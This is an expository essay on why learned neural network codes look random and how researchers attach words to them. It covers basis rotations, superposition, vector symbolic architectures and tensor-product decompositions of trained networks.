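# Why the Learned Codes of Neural Networks Look Random, and How Words Are Attached to Them

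## Why a learned code looks like noise

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a long list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of numbers (the weights), usually applies a simple function to the result, and passes the new list on. Training adjusts the weights bit by bit until the outputs come out right, but nobody decides what the lists in between should look like. The list a layer produces for an input is its activation. Because the order of the entries matters, an activation is also a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per entry.

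A small language model may produce an activation of 1,280 numbers for every word it processes, none of them with a name. The later layers get sensible outputs from these numbers, so the numbers must contain information about the input. Much research tries to attach words to that information, for example by matching one direction in the space with dogs and another with French text. A label may be right because it describes what the code does in the network, or only because it describes something that goes along with the code, as a falling barometer goes along with rain. Much of the difficulty is telling these two cases apart, but the first and simpler obstacle is that the codes look random even when they are perfectly orderly.

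### Distributed codes and word vectors

The most readable code gives every symbol an entry of its own. With six symbols, each becomes a list of five 0s and a single 1. Ferrone and Zanzotto (2017), in *Symbolic, Distributed and Distributional Representations for Natural Language Processing*, call this a local representation, and point out that it grows with the vocabulary and makes every symbol equally unlike every other. Their alternative describes a word by its properties: how many vowels, how many consonants, how many characters that are not letters. "Mouse" becomes (3, 2, 0) and "a" becomes (1, 0, 0). Three numbers now do the work of six, each word uses several numbers, and each number serves many words. That is a distributed code. (The opening and closing brackets in their example both come out as (0, 0, 1), so a compact code can also lose distinctions.)

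Brains probably work in a similar way. Thousands of neurons firing together can represent a purple Volkswagen, and the same neurons firing differently can represent a pink Cadillac. In Quanta Magazine's *A New Approach to Computation Reimagines Artificial Intelligence*, the neuroscientist Bruno Olshausen argues that giving every combination of properties its own neuron would implausibly require one just for detecting purple Volkswagens.

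In the vowels-and-consonants code, each number has a name because somebody chose the properties, but training produces numbers without names. Ferrone and Zanzotto call a code human-interpretable if each dimension has a specific meaning, and merely decodable if the individual numbers are obscure but some procedure recovers the symbols from the whole. Most learned codes are merely decodable, so attaching words to them means finding that procedure.

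Word vectors are the best-known learned codes for language. *Lecture 7*, a set of University of Toronto course notes by Grosse, describes a network that learns them by predicting the next word of a sentence from the few words before it. Each word has an arbitrary index and a vector, which is a column of numbers in a lookup table. Training adjusts these vectors along with the network's other weights, so each word's vector depends on the words that appear near it. "Students" and "colleges" are both plural, and "are" is a likely next word after either, so the network predicts better if their vectors have something in common.

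The usual measure of likeness between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them: multiply them entry by entry, add up, and divide by both lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they stand at right angles. Take three words with codes of just two numbers: cat (1, 0), dog (0.8, 0.6) and car (0, 1). All three have length 1. The cosine of cat and dog is 0.8, that of dog and car 0.6, that of cat and car 0. (These numbers are invented, and real word vectors have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show nearly everything that goes wrong.)

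### The axes are free

Suppose that the next layer multiplies the code h by weights W. Now rotate every code by a fixed rotation Q, so that h becomes Qh, and replace W by WQᵀ, where Qᵀ is the rotation that undoes Q. The layer computes (WQᵀ)(Qh) = W(QᵀQ)h = Wh, which is what it computed before. Here is the example turned by 30 degrees, with a next layer whose weights are (1, 0) before the rotation and (0.866, 0.500) after it:

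| Word | Code | Rotated code | Next layer's output, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (0.866, 0.500) | 1 |
| dog | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.393, 0.920) | 0.8 |
| car | (0, 1) | (−0.500, 0.866) | 0 |

Every number in the codes has changed, but the three cosines are still 0.8, 0.6 and 0, and the outputs are the same. Training scores only the outputs, so it doesn't favor either column of codes. It determines what the network computes but not the basis, which is the set of axes along which the numbers are measured.

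In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, this argument applies to the residual stream, a running vector to which each layer adds its output. The layers contain nonlinear steps, but these don't spoil the argument, because the rotation can be undone before they act and reapplied afterward. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) writes a layer as F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x), where σ is the nonlinear step. If the stream x is rotated to Qx, replacing W_in by W_inQᵀ cancels the rotation before σ acts, and replacing W_out by QW_out rotates the layer's output to match the stream. The argument also holds for attention, the operation by which a transformer compares words at different positions. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves this and shows that each attention head allows a further rotation of its own, because rotating the vectors on both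 sides of a comparison in the same way leaves their products unchanged.

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove the result for a whole transformer, provided that the normalization between layers only divides the vector by its length. A common variant, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average of the entries, which singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues handle this by folding the subtraction into the neighbouring weights. They then rotate the stream so that its directions of greatest variation lie along the axes, and delete the axes with the least variation. With up to 25% of its parameters removed, the 70-billion-parameter LLAMA-2 model kept 99% of its original performance on tasks for which it was given no examples.

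In practice, the axes of trained models are approximately arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 numbers. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 positions in the stream held extreme values at some point, which should not happen if no axis is special. But randomly rotating the whole model hardly changed its loss, and using a different random starting point changed it more. Elhage and colleagues also trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the ordinary one, and the extreme values vanished from the stream. The model can therefore perform as well without special axes, and something in training produces them as a side effect.

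The main suspected cause is Adam, the standard procedure for turning errors into weight changes, because it scales the step for each weight separately and so depends on the axes in which the weights are written. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a follow-up on the forum LessWrong, describes a thought experiment in which a network's parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterward. Plain gradient descent produces the same model as it would without the rotations, but Adam produces a different one. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) lists two parts of a model that can also hold the axes in place, an output vocabulary table that stays fixed during training and normalization factors that scale each entry separately.

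There is much less freedom to change the code inside a layer, where a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, acts on each entry separately. ReLU turns (0, −1) into (0, 0). But if (0, −1) is first rotated 90 degrees counterclockwise, it becomes (1, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. No later matrix can undo this difference, since every matrix sends (0, 0) to (0, 0). In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes of code various functions allow. ReLU allows only reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive factor, while the S-shaped logistic function allows only reordering.

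They checked this on small image classifiers by transforming the code at one layer, freezing everything up to it, and retraining the rest. The networks recovered much better from reordering and rescaling than from a random rotation. This makes single units inside a layer special in a way that single entries of the residual stream are not, although how readable the units are is disputed. Even inside a layer, two networks are not simply shuffled copies of each other. When Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one trained network to the late layers of another, a map that only reordered and rescaled the units lowered accuracy by less than about 10% at most layers, but an unrestricted linear map did better still.

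### The random starting point picks a code

Which of these equivalent codes a network learns depends mostly on chance, because training begins from random weights and takes its examples in random order. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained a network several times from scratch to compress images of handwritten digits into two numbers and rebuild the images from them. When each image's two numbers are plotted as a point, the clouds of points have nearly the same shape in every run but are rotated relative to one another. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) sums up the same experiment by saying that runs preserve the angles between codes but not their absolute positions.

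The harder test used two published sets of English word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, which differ in training text as well as in random start. For about 20,000 words that occur in both, Moschella and colleagues compared each word's vector in one set with its vector in the other. The average cosine was 0.01. They then replaced each vector by a list of its cosines with 300 randomly chosen anchor words, the same 300 in both sets, and compared again. Now the average was 0.86, and the nearest neighbour of a word in the other set was usually the word itself. So the two sets agree about which words resemble which, and almost none of that agreement shows in the raw numbers. (0.86 isn't 1, either. That training preserves angles is an assumption of the method, and it holds only roughly.)

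*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) examines the residual streams of nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, each trained from a different random start. At most layers, a tool fitted to rebuild one copy's activations from a dictionary of directions did worse on another copy than guessing the average. After a single fitted rotation aligned the two copies, the tool accounted for 85 to 99% of the variance. The rotations looked random. A standard measure of how far a rotation is from no rotation averaged 31.99, close to the 32.00 expected for a random rotation in 512 dimensions.

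The recovered variance is weaker evidence of a match than it looks. In McCann's smaller test model, random noise with the same average and overall spread as the real activations scored 94 to 98%. A high score may therefore mean only that the rotation has aligned the general shapes of the two sets of activations. A stricter check is whether a dictionary entry responds to the same pieces of text in both copies. In Pythia, rotation raised the average correlation from nearly zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer. McCann concludes that rotation explains most of the difference between copies, though it seems safer to say that it explains a good part.

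### In many dimensions, unrelated vectors are all nearly perpendicular

In a space of many dimensions, vectors whose axes don't correspond have cosines near 0, so an average cosine of 0.01 between two vectors for the same word is not evidence that they are unrelated. If we turn a D-dimensional space so that one of two random unit vectors lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first entry of the other vector. The squares of that vector's D entries add up to 1, and no entry is special, so each square is 1/D on average. The cosine is therefore 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√D. The standard deviation is 0.71 in two dimensions, where almost any angle is likely, 0.044 in 512 dimensions, and 0.01 in 10,000.

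A space of 10,000 dimensions has room for only 10,000 exactly perpendicular directions but for millions of nearly perpendicular ones, as Quanta Magazine notes. Anyone who needs distinct symbols can therefore draw vectors at random, record in a codebook what each one stands for, and expect no confusion. But the same property makes an unlabelled activation hard to interpret. If someone compares it with every word vector in the dictionary in the wrong basis, the cosines will cluster around 0 for right and wrong words alike, leaving no partial matches to guide the search.

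The same arithmetic applies within a single vector. Elhage and colleagues point out that if a concept's direction bears no relation to the axes, it contributes about 1/√D of its size to each entry, or about 3% in a stream of 1,280 numbers. Each entry is the sum of many such contributions, so the entries follow a bell curve. Elhage and colleagues used this fact to test for special axes. They measured kurtosis, which is 3 for bell-curve noise. It was far higher in the trained model, but almost exactly 3 after a random rotation, which loses no information. By that measure, the individual entries of an orderly code in arbitrary axes are indistinguishable from noise.

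### Superposition

A layer may also store more concepts than it has dimensions, in directions that overlap slightly. This is called superposition, and unlike the codes described so far, it can't be untangled by a rotation. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated it in small artificial networks, but warned that it was very unclear what would carry over to real ones.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the work since then, gives the smallest possible example. Two features (units of meaning, each 1 if present and 0 if absent) share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. If h is 1, the first is present, and if it is −1, the second is. They cancel only when both are present, which makes h 0, the same as when neither is. If each is present with probability p, independently, a decoder that uses ReLU to separate positive from negative recovers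 a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance. That is 89% for p = 0.1 and 99% for p = 0.01, so rare features can share a dimension with little loss. A linear decoder never recovers more than half the variance, however rare the features are, so a poor result from a linear method does not show that a feature is missing.

Shi and colleagues distinguish superposition from rotation. If two concepts lie on perpendicular axes and are rotated by 45 degrees, every entry responds to both concepts, but rotating back separates them completely. The rotation mixes the basis without creating superposition. With three concepts in two dimensions, some pair must overlap in every basis. The cat, dog and car codes are an example, since dog is exactly 0.8 × cat + 0.6 × car. Given only the vector (0.8, 0.6), nobody can tell whether the input was a dog or a mixture with somewhat more cat than car. Such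 codes work in practice because most concepts are absent most of the time.

Superposition also makes it less certain that angles are stable across networks. Two networks can store the same features but pack them differently, and Shi and colleagues report an analysis in which such networks score lower on standard similarity measures than two networks that share only some of their features.

### Fitting a map from code to word

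If the difference between an unlabelled code and a labelled one is mainly a rotation, a few known pairs should be enough to find it. Let h₁, …, hₙ be activations for inputs whose names are known, and v₁, …, vₙ the word vectors for those names. The linear association map is the matrix A that makes the total squared error Σ‖Ahᵢ − vᵢ‖² as small as possible. Put the activations side by side as the columns of a matrix H, the word vectors as the columns of V, and the answer is

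A = VHᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹.

The inverse exists only if the activations span the whole space, so this needs at least as many pairs as dimensions, or an extra term that penalizes large entries in A.

In two dimensions, two pairs are enough to fit the map. If the rotated codes are the network's activations and the original codes are the word vectors, the pairs for cat and car give H the columns (0.866, 0.500) and (−0.500, 0.866), and V is the identity matrix. The formula then returns the rotation by −30 degrees. This map sends the activation for dog, which was not used in the fit, from (0.393, 0.920) to (0.8, 0.6). The nearest word vector is the one for dog, with a cosine of 1.

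It could do so because dog has the same relation to cat and car in both codes. In a different network, dog might sit at (0.8, −0.6) before the rotation, which is just as close to cat but on the opposite side of cat from car. The activations for cat and car are unchanged, so the fit is the same and its error on those two pairs is still zero. The map sends the new dog to (0.8, −0.6), whose cosine is 0.8 with cat and 0.28 with dog. Dog therefore gets the label "cat", and the fit's zero error doesn't reveal the mistake.

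Adding the pair for dog to the fit does not help. The best compromise sends dog to (0.8, 0), exactly in the direction of cat, and cat to (1, 0.48), which is closer to dog than to cat, so the two labels swap. No choice of A fits all three pairs exactly, because the displaced code for dog is 0.8 times the code for cat minus 0.6 times the code for car. A linear map that sends cat and car to their own word vectors must therefore send dog to (0.8, −0.6). A map that undoes the rotation and then flips the sign of the second number would fit cat and dog exactly, but it would send car to (0, −1), directly opposite its word vector.

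A map with enough free entries will fit any training pairs, so only held-out pairs can show whether the two codes share a structure. *Social-JEPA* (2026) uses this test to define equivalence between image encoders. Two encoders trained separately on different views of the same scenes count as equivalent if a linear map fitted on some of their paired codes also works on others. A map can fail on held-out pairs even when the engineering is sound, because the network may group things differently from the words.

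### What a word vector can supply

Even if the map works and an anonymous activation lands on the vector for "dog", we can still ask what has acquired a meaning. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Harnad (1990) asked how symbols that a machine manipulates purely by their shapes could mean anything, except to the people who look at them. He compared the machine's position to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more definitions. He proposed building symbols from the bottom up, on representations that come from the senses.

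A word vector is much like an entry in that dictionary. It contains numbers instead of strings of characters, but all the numbers come from other words. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), a philosophical paper on what it calls the vector grounding problem, distinguishes relational grounding (a stable place among other items) from referential grounding (a connection to things in the world). Word vectors plainly have relational grounding. The paper argues that any referential grounding they have comes from traces left in text by people who do refer to things. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models circumvent the grounding problem rather than solve it, because humans had already grounded the words.

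Borrowed grounding is mostly good enough for labelling, because the person who reads "dog" in the table has met dogs and can connect the word to the animal. Word vectors don't, however, provide a neutral standard of similarity. "Hot" and "cold" appear in similar sentences, so their vectors tend to be close, but there is no reason for a network trained on photographs or thermometer readings to place them close together. Mismatches like dog landing on the wrong side of cat can easily occur whenever the code and the words come from different kinds of data.

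### Present or used

The next layer in the example had the weights (1, 0) in the original axes, so its output is the first number of the code. That output is 0.8 for both the ordinary dog and the displaced one at (0.8, −0.6). The layer's output for a dog is therefore the same in both networks, yet the association map labels one code "dog" and the other "cat". The labels differ only because of the second number, which does not affect the layer's output.

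Information can thus be present in a code without the network using it. A probe, a small model trained to recover a chosen fact from activations, could recover the second number without error even if no later computation depended on it. Large output weights don't show that a component matters either. In a small transformer trained to check sequences of brackets, McCann found two attention heads whose output weights were about as large as those of heads that mattered, but disabling either one changed the loss by less than 0.0001.

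Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels for this reason. The lowest level is the claim that some decoder does better than a guess made without the code. The fifth requires that changing the feature inside the network changes the behaviour along the supposed pathway. The sixth also requires the account to predict the results of changes it was not fitted to. A label that holds up at those two levels is faithful, meaning that it is true of what the code does. The cat and dog labels fail at the fifth level, because flipping the second number from 0.6 to −0.6 changes the label but leaves the output at 0.8. Lowering the first number to 0 reduces the output to that of a car.

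## Symbols that are random vectors, by design and by learning

Attaching words to codes is easy when the words come first. In a vector symbolic architecture, a designer lists the concepts, assigns each one a random vector in a codebook, and only then computes with the vectors.

Plate, Kanerva and Gayler developed the best-known versions in the 1990s. These use different kinds of numbers and different ways of multiplying two vectors, but otherwise work much alike. Kleyko, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Vector Symbolic Architectures as a Computing Framework for Nanoscale Hardware*, explain the whole family through Gayler's version, which is the easiest to follow by hand. (Their own interest is in tiny, unreliable circuits. A symbol spread over thousands of entries survives errors in many of them.)

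### A record made of random vectors

In Gayler's version, a symbol is a hypervector with, for example, 10,000 entries, each set to 1 or −1 at random with equal probability. With so many entries, any two such vectors are nearly perpendicular. Suppose the codebook lists France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo and a few thousand other words, and we want one vector that stores which capital belongs to which country.

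We first bind each country to its capital by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry, an operation written ⊙. France ⊙ Paris is again a list of 1s and −1s, and it resembles neither France nor Paris. Multiplying by France a second time undoes the binding, because every entry of France squares to 1. Then we bundle the two products, which just means adding them. Unlike a product, a sum resembles each of its parts. The record is

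s = France ⊙ Paris + Japan ⊙ Tokyo.

To look up the capital of France, we unbind the record by multiplying it by France:

France ⊙ s = Paris + (France ⊙ Japan ⊙ Tokyo).

The part in brackets is a product of three unrelated random vectors. It looks like a fresh random vector and matches nothing in the codebook, so it acts as noise. Here are six of the 10,000 entries:

| Vector | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
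|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Paris | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Japan | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Tokyo | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Record s | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| France ⊙ s | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

About half the entries of the noise match those of Paris, and in those places the result is 2 or −2, with the sign of Paris. The other entries cancel to 0. Multiplying the result by Paris entry by entry and adding up the products therefore gives about 5,000 × 2 = 10,000. The result has length √(5,000 × 4) ≈ 141 and Paris has length 100, so their cosine is 10,000/(141 × 100), or about 0.71. The cosine with every other word in the codebook, including Tokyo, is about 0.

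In the last step, the clean-up memory compares the noisy answer with every vector in the codebook and returns the closest one. Here that is the exact vector for Paris, which can then go into another query. Records with more pairs are noisier. With k pairs, the cosine falls to about 1/√k, so for 100 pairs it is 0.1, which is still ten standard deviations above chance. Kleyko and colleagues report that the number of items a record can hold grows roughly in proportion to the length of its vector.

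France ⊙ Paris equals Paris ⊙ France, so binding does not record their order. When order matters, designers also shuffle the entries of a vector in a fixed way to mark its position.

### The same record without its codebook

If someone deletes the codebook but keeps the record, only a list of 10,000 numbers remains, each 2, −2 or 0. There is no longer a vector for France to multiply the list by, or a vector for Paris to compare the result with.

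No calculation can recover these vectors from the record. If X is any list of 1s and −1s, replacing France with X ⊙ France and Paris with X ⊙ Paris leaves their product unchanged, because X ⊙ X is all 1s. The record is therefore the same for 2 to the power of 10,000 different choices of the two vectors, much as a layer's output stays the same under any rotation of its code. The names are also arbitrary. If the designer had assigned the same four vectors to copper, Cu, gold and Au, the record would contain the same numbers but hold two chemical symbols instead of two capitals.

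The codebook alone is not enough to decode a record. Kleyko and colleagues point out that decoding also needs the operations that combined the original vectors. Binding produces a vector unlike either of its parts, so the record's cosine with Paris is about 0, and searching for the nearest entry finds nothing. If a record is the product of three unknown vectors, one from each of three lists of 100, there are a million combinations to try. A resonator network shortens the search, though it still needs the three lists. Its first guess for each factor is a blend of all the candidates. To improve a guess, it unbinds the record with the guesses for the other two factors, compares the result with the list of candidates, and adjusts the blend. It repeats this until the guesses settle.

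Hanley, Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly (2025), in *Hey Pentti, We Did (More of) It!*, make a memory of known symbols part of the definition of a vector symbolic architecture. The symbols may be random vectors, photographs or the word vectors of a trained network. Hanley and colleagues use mostly random ones to run the programming language Lisp, with whole-number arithmetic, entirely in vectors. They describe the resulting states as "inherently interpretable", which is true as long as the reader also has the memory.

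### Random codes that acquire meaning from text

Random symbols have a drawback for language, because the vectors for dog and cat are as unlike as those for dog and Tokyo. BEAGLE, a model of word learning that Jones and Mewhort published in 2007, keeps the random vectors but learns from text which words are similar. *Outperforming Word2Vec on Analogy Tasks with Random Projections* (Demski, Ustun and colleagues, 2014) describes how BEAGLE gives each word a random environment vector, which never changes, and a lexical vector, which it builds up from text. Whenever "dog" occurs in a sentence with "leash", BEAGLE adds the environment vector of leash to the lexical vector of dog. To record word order, it also binds together the vectors of neighbouring words, using a more elaborate multiplication devised by Plate, and adds the products to the lexical vector.

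Suppose *dog* has occurred once each with *bark*, *leash*, *fur* and *tail*, and *cat* once each with *purr*, *claw*, *fur* and *tail* (an invented example, ignoring word order). Each lexical vector is the sum of four nearly perpendicular vectors of length 1, so its length is about 2. The two sums share *fur* and *tail*, so their cosine is about 2/(2 × 2) = 0.5, although the environment vectors of *dog* and *cat* are still almost perpendicular. If we drew all the environment vectors again, every number in the vectors would change, but the cosine would still be about 0.5 because it depends only on which words occurred together.

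BEAGLE's codes also remain readable. The dot product of the lexical vector of "dog" and the environment vector of "leash" is roughly the number of times the two words occurred together. Anyone with the table of environment vectors can therefore split a lexical vector, at least approximately, into parts that each correspond to a known word.

Demski and colleagues tested a simpler relative of BEAGLE on analogies such as "big is to biggest as small is to what?" Their model records word order by multiplying each neighbour's vector by a random vector for its position. With vectors of 512 numbers and a billion bytes of Wikipedia, it answered 46.5% correctly, against 41.7% for Word2Vec, which learns its vectors by training. It scored 35.2% using only which words appear near each other, and 5.5% using only word order. But it stopped improving with more text. On the whole English Wikipedia, with vectors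 of 600 numbers, it scored 46.6% and Word2Vec scored 62.7%. A newer release of Word2Vec also did better in early tests. With enough text, training produced the better vectors, but they can't be separated into named parts because they weren't built from a table of named vectors.

### The Tensor Product Recurrent Network

People might still be able to inspect the symbols that a network learns for itself. Most attempts to build or find such symbols use the tensor product, another kind of binding, which Smolensky proposed in 1990. It multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of another, so two vectors of 10 numbers give a 10-by-10 table. One vector represents a thing, called the filler, and the other represents its role, or place in a structure. In "cats chase dogs", "cats" fills the role of subject and "dogs" the role of object. Adding the tables for all the words gives a code for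 the sentence, which differs from the code for "dogs chase cats".

If the role vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, multiplying the summed table by the vector for "subject" returns exactly the vector for cats, with no noise to clean up. But structures with many levels need very large tables. In *Learning and analyzing vector encoding of symbolic representations*, Fernandez, Çelikyılmaz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to encode symbol structures and answer queries about them. They argue that such training can find encodings that fit in fairly small spaces and need no clean-up, but these encodings come without a codebook.

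Palangi, Smolensky and colleagues (2017), in *Question-Answering with Grammatically-Interpretable Representations*, combined design with learning. Their Tensor Product Recurrent Network has, in effect, a codebook whose symbols have no assigned meanings. The designers fix the number of symbols and roles, and training determines their vectors and how the network uses them. The network answers questions from SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, by marking the stretch of a passage that contains the answer. It is a modified version of BiDAF, an existing system, with a new layer that reads the passage and the question word by word.

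For each word, the new layer combines the word's vector with its own output for the previous word. From these it computes a weight for each of 100 symbols and 20 roles. Each symbol and role has a learned vector of 10 numbers. The layer takes a weighted sum of the symbol vectors and another of the role vectors, and outputs the tensor product of the two sums, a table of 100 numbers. The symbols and roles have no meaning before training.

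So far, nothing prevents the layer from blending all 100 symbols at once, which would make them impossible to name one by one. Training therefore includes a penalty on each list of weights a:

Q(a) = Σaᵢ²(1 − aᵢ)² + (Σaᵢ² − 1)².

The penalty is 0 only when one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. Two weights of 0.5 give a penalty of 0.375, and two weights of 1 give a penalty of 1. But the penalty was multiplied by 0.00001 in training, so it counted very little, and nothing enforces a single choice afterward. Palangi and colleagues wanted the choices to be only roughly discrete because they thought strict symbols were too rigid for language.

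The new layer cost almost nothing in performance. The network's answer matched the reference exactly on 66.6% of test questions, against 67.1% for BiDAF. (This was a larger version, with 600 symbols and 100 roles. The version that Palangi and colleagues interpreted had 100 and 20.)

### Naming the roles afterward

After training, Palangi and colleagues looked at which words in the questions gave each role a high weight, and searched for a grammatical notion that fitted them. These are the clearest matches:

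| Role | Proposed meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Determiner | 96% of words with a high weight are determiners; 70% of all uses of "a", "an" and "the" have a high weight |
| 17 | Predicate | 82% of its words are verbs or adjectives; only 4% of all verbs have this role |
| 10 | Plural | Every "areas" is above a weight of 0.25, every "area" below it |
| 6 | Subject | High for 111 of 124 uses of "he" and all 77 of "they", but for only 1 of 27 uses of "him" and none of 34 of "them" |
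| 1 | Question phrase | Covers "how many teams", "what kind of buildings" |

The match is approximate, as Palangi and colleagues acknowledge. "Predicate" describes the words in role 17 fairly well, but role 17 can't be how the network handles predicates in general if 96% of verbs are outside it. The analysts also had some freedom in finding a match, because they set the threshold for a high weight separately for each role and could choose any grammatical description that fitted.

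The evidence for "subject" has a different weakness. English pronouns are convenient because their form shows whether they are subjects or objects, but this also means that "he" and "him" are different words with different input vectors. Role 6 might respond to the words "he" and "they" rather than to their being subjects. A noun that looks the same in both positions would be a better test.

The phrase "Doctor Who", which occurs often in the questions, comes closer to such a test. In "the first Doctor Who serial" it names a television program, but in a question about what "the first Doctor Who" sees it works as a common noun. A standard part-of-speech tagger got 46 of 185 cases wrong. Reading a high weight on role 7 as "common noun" and a low one as "name" got only 7 wrong. The word "Doctor" is the same in every case, so the network must be using the context. It is less clear how far the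 result extends beyond this one phrase.

The symbols are harder to name than the roles. For each symbol, Palangi and colleagues listed the words closest to it and judged by eye whether they belonged together. Ten of the twelve months share symbol 29. The list for symbol 27 includes printmaker, composer and mathematician, which suggests "occupation", but also "how" and "strict". The list for symbol 6, which they read as "geopolitical unit", includes Belgium, Australia and Europe, but also "flexibility" and "freedom", and the closest word is "abolished". Symbol 2 (phrase, wrong, God, nickname) has no obvious theme.

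Some mistakes suggest that the symbols affect the answers. Asked what type of TV show Doctor Who is, the network gave "Who" symbol 52, which it otherwise used for the question word "who", and answered "Time Lord", which would be a sensible answer to a question about who somebody is. Palangi and colleagues report that the rate of such errors was 44% when "Who" had the wrong symbol and 9% when it had the symbol for a name. This correlation doesn't show that the wrong symbol caused the wrong answer, because an unusual sentence could cause both. An intervention could test this by replacing symbol 52 with the symbol for a name and checking whether the answer changes.

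### Symbols that only an outsider can't see

The Tensor Product Recurrent Network has built-in places for symbols, but networks without them may also use symbols. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a neural network could deal systematically with new combinations only by implementing a symbol system. Monner and Reggia (2013), in *Emergent latent symbol systems in recurrent neural networks*, suspected that some networks do this without anyone noticing. The symbols would be latent only "from our perspective as outside observers", while the rest of the network could use them without difficulty.

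Monner and Reggia's own network received a description of a scene with two to four blocks, pyramids or cylinders, followed by a sentence as a stream of speech sounds, such as "the small pyramids are on the blue block". It then had to identify the objects and relations in the sentence. They trained 20 copies on 5 million examples each, out of more than 10 billion possible scenes. On average, the copies got every answer right in 95% of new trials.

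Monner and Reggia then repeatedly removed parts of the network and retrained it, until any further cut ruined its performance. The smallest version was about a third of the original size and performed equally well. Most of what remained was entry-by-entry multiplication (binding) and addition (bundling). For a small object with the label L1, for example, the network multiplies a learned pattern for "small" by a learned pattern for L1 and adds the product to its memory.

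In Gayler's scheme, a single vector per concept serves both to look things up and to recognize the answer. In Monner and Reggia's comparisons, the trained network's patterns for these two jobs were each other's closest match only 26% of the time, though they should be nearly the same if the network followed that scheme. Monner and Reggia realized that the patterns needn't match. The network could multiply the look-up patterns of all features, such as "small" and "blue", by one hidden vector. Looking up a feature would then return an object's label multiplied by that vector, and the output layer could learn to recognize labels in that form. A second hidden vector, shared by all the labels, would do the same for look-ups from a label to a feature. If the two hidden vectors differ, the look-up pattern for "small" won't resemble the pattern that recognizes "small" as an answer. The hidden vectors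 can be arbitrary, just as X could be any list of 1s and −1s in the France record, which made that record unreadable.

The revised scheme predicts that certain products of the network's patterns should match one another. They matched in 212 of 216 comparisons (98%) for the cut-down network and in 169 of 216 (78%) for the original, larger one. Monner and Reggia revised the scheme after the standard version had failed, but random patterns would produce only about 6 matches, so hindsight is an unlikely explanation. A more serious limitation is that the network's memory cells already contained gates that multiply, so binding was available from the start. Cutting a network down by hand also takes a lot of reasoning about its particular design.

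### Rebuilding a learned code from its parts

The association maps of the previous section map a code to a label. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, instead predicted the code from the labels. They trained an encoder to turn a sequence of up to six digits into one vector and a decoder to reproduce the digits from that vector. In the sequence 5, 2, 4, the digits are the fillers, and the analyst proposes the roles, which might be positions from the left, positions from the right, or both at once (bidirectional roles).

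Their tensor product decomposition network then learns a vector for every digit and every role, and a final linear map, so that the sum of the tensor products comes as close as possible to the encoder's vector. To test the result, McCoy and colleagues replaced the encoder with the fitted model and left the decoder unchanged. If the decoder still produces the right digits, the rebuilt code contains the information the decoder needs, in a form it can use.

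For a network that reads from left to right, bidirectional roles gave an accuracy of over 99%. Positions from the left gave 87%, and positions from the right only 11%. For a network built around tree structures, only roles based on positions in a tree worked well. None of the proposed roles worked well for a network that reads in both directions, though that network was itself right only 83% of the time. Because the method can fail, its successes are stronger evidence.

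It also found that, for four published networks that encode English sentences, a bag of words did about as well as any other scheme on most tests. A bag of words gives every word the same role and so ignores order. Structure helped some networks in judging whether one sentence follows from another. For one of these, SPINN, a classifier made the same judgment on the rebuilt code as on the original in 76% of cases with tree roles and 58% with a bag of words. For Skip-thought, another of the four, no scheme exceeded 37%.

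In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) presented ROLE, a method that learns the roles along with the vectors, so researchers don't have to propose them. They applied it to a network trained on SCAN, a set of simple commands that the network must turn into sequences of actions. When they edited the network's internal codes according to the structure they had found, the output changed as their analysis predicted.

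### DISCOVER and large language models

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, bring the method, which they call DISCOVER, to large language models. The equation for a code is

E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

where fᵢ and rᵢ are the vectors of a filler and its role, ⊗ is the tensor product, and W and b turn the summed table into a vector in the network's own axes. Because W can include any rotation, it doesn't matter that the individual numbers of the code look random.

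The equation is quite restrictive. For instance, if roles are positions from the left, the code for the letters Q M Z, minus the code for Q S, plus the code for V S, must equal the code for V M Z. McCoy and colleagues first checked the equation on small networks that copy, reverse or interleave letters. They trained ten networks for each combination of task and architecture, using four architectures, including one without gates. With bidirectional roles, the decoder produced the whole correct output from the rebuilt code more than 99% of the time on average in all but one combination, and at least 97% of the time in that one. A scheme that used each letter's two neighbours as its role did worse, although it had 729 roles to fit instead of 21, so a large number of adjustable parts is not enough for a good fit.

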